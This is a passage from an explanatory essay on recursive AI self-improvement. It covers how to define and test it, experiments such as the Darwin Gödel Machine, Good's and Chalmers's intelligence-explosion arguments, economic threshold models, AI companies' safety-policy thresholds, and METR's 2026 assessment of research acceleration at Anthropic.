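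The boundary can also include a whole laboratory, with its people, models, automatic tests and computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that such a laboratory can improve recursively without any AI rewriting itself, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. It calls this process "autonomous" only when AI does much of the work of proposing, testing and introducing improvements, with limited human direction. Yampolskiy calls a mixed human-AI team's progress "indirect" and doubts that it is self-improvement while the human scientists stay the same.

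Counting people as part of the system makes the definition easier to meet but less informative about machines. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so the computer industry might have qualified as a self-improving system long before anyone built strong AI. Sunehag would include both people and machines but count their work separately.

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 researcher hours and 1,000 machine hours to make a certain gain. With the resulting model, it needs 40 researcher hours and 5,000 machine hours for the next comparable gain. Human work has fallen by 60 per cent while machine work has grown fivefold, so the test result depends on which kind of work the tester counts. Progress may be faster whichever is counted. If the laboratory can supply 10 researcher hours and 1,000 machine hours a day, the first gain takes at least ten days and the second at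 least five.

### Compilers, training code and laboratories

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that becomes perhaps 20 per cent more efficient the first time it does this, 3 per cent the second time, and stops improving after a few more rounds. The compiler improves itself without human help, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

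Whether any of the compiler's gains count as recursive depends on the target the tester sets. Suppose the original compiler takes 100 seconds to process its own code and the improved one takes 80. If the target is a gain of at least 3 per cent, the original reaches it in 100 seconds and its successor in 80, so the successor passes for one round. If the target is 20 per cent, the successor can never reach it. The sequence of improvements soon ends in both cases.

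A program that modifies itself is not guaranteed even an initial improvement. A system called STOP runs a code-improving program on that program's own source code. *Dalek* (2026) reports that the program's average performance rose from round to round when the underlying model was GPT-4, but fell with weaker models.

Suppose a language model rewrites its own training code so that training takes 20 per cent less time. If the laboratory trains the successor on the same data in the same way, the successor will be no more able, so the change does not yet count as self-improvement under a definition that requires higher ability. It does count if the laboratory spends the saved time on further training and the successor scores higher.

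If an AI model finds a way to speed up its own training code, the speedup may count as a recursive gain if the code is considered part of the system, since the next round of training will be faster too. If the system is only the model, a tester has to find out whether the new model is better at finding such speedups than the old one would be, which a single faster training run cannot show.

The third case is a laboratory whose model writes most of its code. That share does not measure how much work the next gain takes. If people still decide what to try and wait weeks for each experiment, the next gain may be as hard to achieve as the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise says that AI's growing part in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. The amount of code is no better as evidence. Sunehag notes that GitHub, a website where programmers store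 and share code, recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. That count does not measure how many of the changes made anything better.

Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate even as comparable advances take increasing work, if enough people and machines are added, so faster progress alone would not show that AI meets the self-improvement definition. A laboratory would have to compare the work required for similar gains, which is harder than measuring how much AI speeds up particular research tasks.

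### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known attempt to build a self-improving program out of language models. Their system tries each change to itself and measures the result, instead of requiring proof that the change will help. They argue that such proof is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might seem useful for a coding agent (a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code) but end up confusing it.

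It begins with one simple coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each of 80 rounds goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
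4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent enters the archive if it can still edit code.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. For Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, they used Claude to edit themselves and o3-mini to do the tasks. The models' weights never changed. The agents improved only their harness, the code around the model, for example by learning to view only part of a file or to attempt a task several times and choose the best result.

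Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one part disabled. In the fixed-improver version, the original agent made every change, so later agents could get better at the tasks but never made the changes themselves. The table shows the best agent's score on the subset of tasks used during each run.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
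| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the system had not used to choose agents.

With a fixed improver, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. More than half of the progress therefore did not require the improver itself to improve. Removing the archive, which people designed and the agents could not change, reduced performance more than keeping the improver fixed. The evidence for recursion is the remaining 11 and 10 points, together with the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3 per cent in the full system and 32.5 per cent with the fixed improver. This difference suggests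 that the full system's later agents made fewer crippling mistakes when they changed themselves.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues argue in effect that spending more on the fixed improver would have helped little, because its gains tapered off early. They repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar scores, but they report only one score for the fixed improver. *Dalek* also cites a 2026 comparison in which automatic changes to a harness did not consistently beat using the same amount of computing for more attempts at each task.

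Some of the new features also helped when the agent ran on a different model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent in the best agent from SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 per cent in the starting agent. The best agent from Polyglot raised the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. That agent may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the stronger model did not share.

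### Whether the improver got better

In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) used newer models to repeat the fixed-improver control, in which the original agent makes every change. Their evolving agents rewrote themselves for ten generations, using records of earlier rewrites but no benchmark results. With DeepSeek models, the average score on 120 SWE-bench tasks rose from 81.7 to 86.7 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the fixed improver. With GPT-5.6 models, it rose from 75.0 to 76.2 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for the fixed improver. The gaps between the evolving and fixed improvers are about three and a half tasks and two tasks out of 120, small enough that luck could explain them.

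Even a large gap between a run with a changing improver and a run with a fixed one would leave some doubt about its cause. Over many rounds, the runs produce different agents, so the two improvers are soon working on different material, and one lucky early change could put a run ahead for good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a swap test instead. The tester gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce on tasks not used to select them.

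Few researchers compare earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only 4 made this one.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares an original improver with its updated version on the same system and with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2, which is direct evidence of a better improver. The gains still shrank over five rounds, and the update only delayed their levelling off from the fourth round to the fifth.

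Sunehag's criterion and the swap test can therefore disagree. The swap test gives both improvers the same problem, so it shows whether a machine has learned to do better research. Sunehag's criterion compares each system's attempt to improve on itself, which may get harder as the easy gains run out, so it is more useful for judging whether progress will keep up its pace. A more skilful improver whose gains keep shrinking on an equal budget would pass the swap test and fail Sunehag's criterion.

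The Darwin Gödel Machine did badly on a related test outside programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took agents that a customised version of the system had evolved for judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, and asked them to produce better graders of mathematics solutions. In 50 attempts, the agents made little or no progress. The system's original design assumes that doing a task and improving oneself take the same skills. This is plausible for programming, but getting better at writing poetry, for example, does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

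*Hyperagents* therefore made the instructions for self-improvement editable as well. On judging papers, the new system scored 0.71, while a version with a fixed improver stayed at zero. The gap overstates the gain, because the starting agent scored zero partly for giving answers in the wrong format. More convincingly, the new system's evolved improvers also produced much better graders of mathematics, a task they had not worked on before. They had developed methods useful for many kinds of improvement, such as keeping a record of what had worked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish improvement that speeds itself up.

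### Self-improvement and general ability

Recursive improvement does not require much intelligence. Sunehag describes a program that looks up strings of 0s and 1s in an unsorted catalogue. As it searches, it sorts entries into groups by their digits and keeps the groups it does not yet need. Later searches can start from those groups, so for several rounds each improvement takes less work than the last. The program meets Sunehag's criterion for those rounds, although it can only find entries in a catalogue.

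A supporter of the definition could answer that only self-improvement through real AI research should count. A system that could do such research might build a successor with any ability it lacked. But this would make self-improvement a reason to expect strong AI later, because the system itself could still fail at most other tasks.

The plan could stall on physical tasks such as housework. A coding agent can test a change quickly and undo it if it fails. A robot that practises washing up takes much longer over each attempt, wears out its gripper and can't undo the damage when it breaks a plate. Software that excelled at AI research could design better experiments for robots, but somebody would still have to run them. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) reviewed robots that learn from experience and found none for which a study had isolated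 a gain due to recursion. By their strict standard, what a system learned from past repairs must make it better at revising how the robot learns, and the system must then use that knowledge to improve itself again. A tester would check the last step by having the system revise itself once with the knowledge and once without it.

General ability does not guarantee self-improvement either. Most people cannot do AI research, so a machine that matched a well-educated adult in every ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' list might also be unable to do it. Some adults do become AI researchers after years of study, and a machine with the same capacity to learn might plausibly get there sooner. But that depends on how well the machine learns over years, which a profile of its present abilities does not measure.

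Stricter definitions of strong AI come closer to implying the ability to improve AI. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every desk occupation. AI research is largely a desk occupation, so such a system could presumably do much of the work of improving AI. Whether it improved itself would still depend on whether its owners gave it computers, data and permission to change its successor, though withholding these would not make it any less able.

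Self-improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong AI as the other definitions describe it. It can still be evidence of strong AI, but how strong that evidence is depends on what improves. A coding agent's improvement to its file editor is little evidence of other abilities. If a system discovered, with little human help, training methods that made its successors better at law, biology and conversation, we would have much more reason to expect general ability. Interest in the definition comes largely from the statistician I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". A machine might do that while still being unable to do everyday physical tasks such as washing dishes.

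## When self-improvement feeds on itself

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

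An ultraintelligent machine is by definition a better designer than any person, but the definition does not guarantee that anyone can build one. The explosion also requires each machine to design a better one in turn, without the gains shrinking so quickly that they add up to little. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit.

Good compared the machine with individual people, but large teams design computers. A machine that outdid every engineer individually might still be a worse designer than the thousand engineers who built it. Its owner could plausibly solve this by running a thousand copies, but the intelligence explosion would then depend on how many computers the owner has as well as on how intelligent the machine is.

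### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises, which assume that no disaster, ban or lack of interest stops the work:

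- **Equivalence:** there will be AI within centuries.
- **Extension:** once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
- **Amplification:** once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Chalmers gives two reasons to accept equivalence. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. An opponent can answer that the brain does something no machine could copy, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers sees little evidence that the brain is not a machine but does not consider the matter settled.

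The extension premise fails if people create AI by a method they cannot improve. Chalmers points out that improving how people have sex does not produce smarter babies, and that simulating a brain more exactly only gives a more exact copy. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning procedure or run it for longer. Language models are a good example, because companies have made them more capable for years by extending similar methods.

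Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, the latest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who designed the first one.

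Chalmers thinks opponents have their best chance here. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each generation would then be more intelligent than the last, but none would be more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

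The thesis also assumes a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" means something, and Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming ability. Under this version, an explosion in programming ability would lead to one in scientific ability only if the two rise together.

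Chalmers's argument works with steady proportional gains. *Against the singularity hypothesis* examines the stronger claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate, causing a discontinuity in human history.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The main evidence for diminishing returns comes from human research. Sunehag reports that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen while its productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research.

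AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, and they can't be repeated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives as examples removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, progress will be quick at first and then slow down.

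A defender of Good can reply that AI research differs from other industries because its product can do research, whereas a better variety of wheat does not produce more plant breeders. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. The outcome depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Bloom's findings are strong evidence that the difficulty is real, but they cannot show which will grow faster in AI research.

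### Experiments that need computers

Extra researchers help less if they have to queue for computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. Its two models gave conflicting estimates, ranging from easy replacement to nearly fixed proportions. If the proportions are nearly fixed, a million AI researchers would achieve little without more computers. Researchers with better judgement could run fewer and more informative experiments, but nobody knows how much computing this would save.

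Training may also be a bottleneck. New algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, so even brilliant ideas might be of little use until a company could afford a larger run. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this difference may have arisen because researchers expected to have larger computers and so looked for methods suited to large runs. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

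### A minimum ability

Another objection is that self-improvement may die out unless the system is capable enough at the start. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) uses "universality" for a hypothetical level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. The idea resembles the mathematician John von Neumann's "complexity barrier", below which he thought machines could build only machines simpler than themselves.

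Self-improving programs had a poor record when Hall wrote. AM and Eurisko, two early learning programs, seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a "bootstrap fallacy". Animals learn too, but Hall observes that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. We would expect these failures if unlimited self-improvement were impossible, but also if it were possible only above a threshold that chimpanzees and the programs had not reached.

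Hall thinks the best evidence that such a level exists is the scientific community, which has kept learning even though every scientist has a limited memory and dies. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a community of scientists. But the scientific community has also grown enormously, and Bloom's findings suggest it had to grow to keep up its pace. Its history is evidence that knowledge has no nearby ceiling, but not that a community of fixed size would make faster and faster progress.

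Hall also distinguishes ability from speed. A much faster machine with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. The 140 figure comes from an estimate of the IQ research scientists need, and human IQ is a poor guide to machines' abilities. Chalmers allows that self-improvement could start far below human intelligence, as with Yudkowsky's seed AI.

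### Turning the dispute into a number

These objections all bear on how much further gain each gain produces. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one unit of improvement lets a system produce r further units, each of which produces another r, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1

Let r be the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's gain. If r is 0.5, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve, a first gain of one unit leads to a total approaching 2. If r is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If r is 1, every round adds the same amount and the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last.

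Feedback can therefore matter greatly without causing an explosion. With an r of 0.9, a laboratory gets ten times as much from each original improvement as it would without feedback. Small errors in r also become important near 1, since raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September, defines a similar number for AI research. It resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each infected person infects:

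R = χ × a / σ

- **a, the recursive gain,** is the proportional increase in research productivity that a small step in AI capability would bring if none of the benefit were lost on the way to the next system.
- **χ (chi), the operational closure,** is the fraction of that benefit, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- **σ (sigma), the frontier hardness,** is the proportional fall in research productivity over the same step because the remaining improvements are harder to make.

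Burtsev measures capability by how much cheaper it has become to complete a fixed set of tasks to the same standard. The effects of a small gain grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose a step in capability would raise research productivity by 6 per cent, half of this benefit reaches the next system, and the step makes further progress 4 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 6/4, or 0.75. If the laboratory improves its testing so that 80 per cent of the benefit reaches the next system, R rises to 1.2, crossing the threshold without any change to the model.

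If "strong AI" means AI whose improvement amplifies itself, it is a property of a research system, including its people, computers and procedures, and not a fixed level of intelligence. The same model could qualify in one laboratory and not in another. A laboratory could also stop qualifying because it had used up the easy ideas, even if its models had not got any worse. R is therefore more useful for describing a situation than for defining a kind of machine.

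The research system can be a whole industry. For example, each unit of gain at either of two similar laboratories might lead to 0.8 further units at the same laboratory and, through published papers or shared software, 0.3 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an explosion alone, but together they would produce 1.1 further units from each unit.

### Speed and self-amplification

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, because the laboratory also uses up easy ideas faster. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that R is above 1. R can also be above 1 while progress is slow, because amplification is weak at first when R is only slightly above 1.

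The time it takes to build a successor also limits the pace. If R is 1.2 and a gain takes six months to improve research, the extra progress can grow by at most about 20 per cent every six months, however many researchers the laboratory has.

Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. In these runs, improvements become harder as capability approaches a limit, AGI lies halfway to that limit, and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. Burtsev set the baseline so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years. The highest values of R in the table follow from the published formula.

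| Feedback | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Just above the threshold | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different patterns and had no direct measurements of them, so these are not forecasts. In the model, even weak feedback, with R far below 1, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the runs where R rises above 1, it falls below 1 again as the limit approaches. A new method that moved the limit could start another period of amplification.

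Some simple equations predict that capability will become infinite on a particular date. Suppose that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and that AI researchers running on the faster computers need one year for the next, then six months, and so on. After four years, speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Ord shows that this requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If a round always takes at least a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, so capability stays finite, although it can still grow faster than exponentially.

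### The economic condition

Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition from economics. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for everything from any feedback at all to full automation. Instead, they ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", which would continue even if human labour, computing and other outside inputs stopped growing.

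Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. In the version that they use for estimates, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when progress is steady. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. The return is lower if ideas get harder to find quickly.
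- **The response of research to AI** is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 per cent. It is low if people or experiments are the bottleneck.
- **The response of AI to efficiency** is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

Given this condition, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress slow if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the productivity of its AI researchers.

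The condition also covers only the abilities that contribute to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which systems rapidly improve at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but not at less clearly defined work.

### What the estimates say about the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5. The product of these two values and the response of research effort to capability exceeds 1 if a one-point rise on the index increases research effort by about 15 per cent or more.

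Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at no more than about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. They think the engineers' figure is too high, and faster engineering does not speed up the rest of research equally. However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

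The comparison also depends heavily on the assumed growth in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when researchers count improvements from every stage of development. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than as evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

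In October 2026 Tadepalli divided the problem differently, arguing that an explosion driven by software needs progress in both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own return to research effort, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

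Tadepalli's best estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95 per cent range from 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. For efficiency the best estimate is only 1.07, so doubling the cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed for self-improvement to sustain itself. The table compares this with earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected.

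| Type of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI systems, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.20 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely on one side of 1. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and these shortages would make an explosion harder.

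Whitfill and Cunningham, in a research note for METR (2026), write that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. They are least certain about the part of their model that covers how better AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress. In Tadepalli's model, the largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, and knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. AI companies could help answer both questions by publishing how much computing they use to train their models and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

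## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

The companies doing AI research have the best data on whether AI is speeding it up. Several have published safety policies with thresholds, which are levels of automation or acceleration at which they plan to take extra precautions. A company could cross one of these thresholds with a system that fails most other tests of strong AI, but the thresholds are the most exact criteria for self-improvement now in use. In 2026, an outside evaluator checked one of them against a company's own data.

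### The two routes in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. One of its thresholds concerns the automation of research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic checks only AI research. It considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

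- **Replacement:** its models could do all the work of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Dramatic acceleration:** AI progress has doubled in speed, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

The first route is a definition by jobs, applied to one company's research staff. It has the same cost limit as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. Anthropic could qualify by this route without dismissing anyone, so someone would have to judge what the models could do if the researchers left.

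The second route has more conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. This last condition comes closest to addressing whether progress can sustain itself, which a doubled rate alone does not show.

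Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic explains the doubling in terms of effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In its example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one, so effective compute has to grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in that year.

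A normal year has two triplings, one from computing and one from algorithms, and a year at double the rate has four. If computing still only triples, algorithms have to supply the other three triplings and become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, where every tripling is an equal step, algorithms are then improving three times as fast as before, although overall progress is only twice as fast.

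The factor of three depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. If algorithms supply a share s of progress on the logarithmic scale, they have to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast to double the total rate of progress. This factor is 3 when s is one half, as in Anthropic's example, and 2.5 when s is two thirds.

Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output. A company whose researchers all worked twice as fast might still be well short of the threshold.

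### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Thresholds avoid some of this confusion by specifying how much work AI must take over or how much faster progress must become.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for self-improvement, "high" and "critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 separates acceleration from automation. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026), so newer versions may differ.

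| Threshold | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the normal rate of progress | All its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI, "high", April 2025 | As if each researcher had gained a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None required |
| OpenAI, "critical", April 2025 | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
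| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially faster than historical rates | The work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

Where a row has two entries, meeting either one is enough. OpenAI's upper level is far more demanding than Anthropic's threshold. At five times the normal rate, Anthropic's example would need ten triplings a year, one from computing and nine from algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast as usual. OpenAI's lower level may well be easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, since giving every researcher an assistant might not double the company's overall progress. Google DeepMind gives no figure for acceleration, so two people could accept the same data and still disagree about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

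In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. ABC News reports that the company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. The intern sounds much like the assistant in OpenAI's "high" level, but the length of the tasks it can do does not measure how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

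### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was carried out from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

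The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, though METR did not ask to try those models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it is useful to know when most of the staff got access to each model. A model can start helping to build its successor at that point, and the public may not know it exists.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not all. The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AECI had been rising by 10 points a year, METR's main estimate would mean it has risen by 19 points a year since October 2025.

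| METR's analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

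A sudden jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's yearly scores are 100, 105, 110, 125 and 130. It improved by 15 points in one year, then went back to its usual 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone fit this pattern, with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. The unreleased models do not fit it, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Estimates rose as those models were included, from about 1.7 in the document accompanying an earlier Anthropic release to METR's 1.9.

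METR's comparison also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. The policy requires progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI, while METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa says Anthropic may have progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025. If so, twice that average could be less than twice the company's best earlier rate. But if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true ratio is larger.

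All these figures concern tasks with clear answers, and even those tasks are becoming less useful for measurement. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, leaving little room to measure further gains. Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the public models' abilities in this field were also getting harder to measure. A benchmark without enough hard questions makes progress look slower than it is, so this problem could hide an acceleration but would not make one appear where there was none.

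### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

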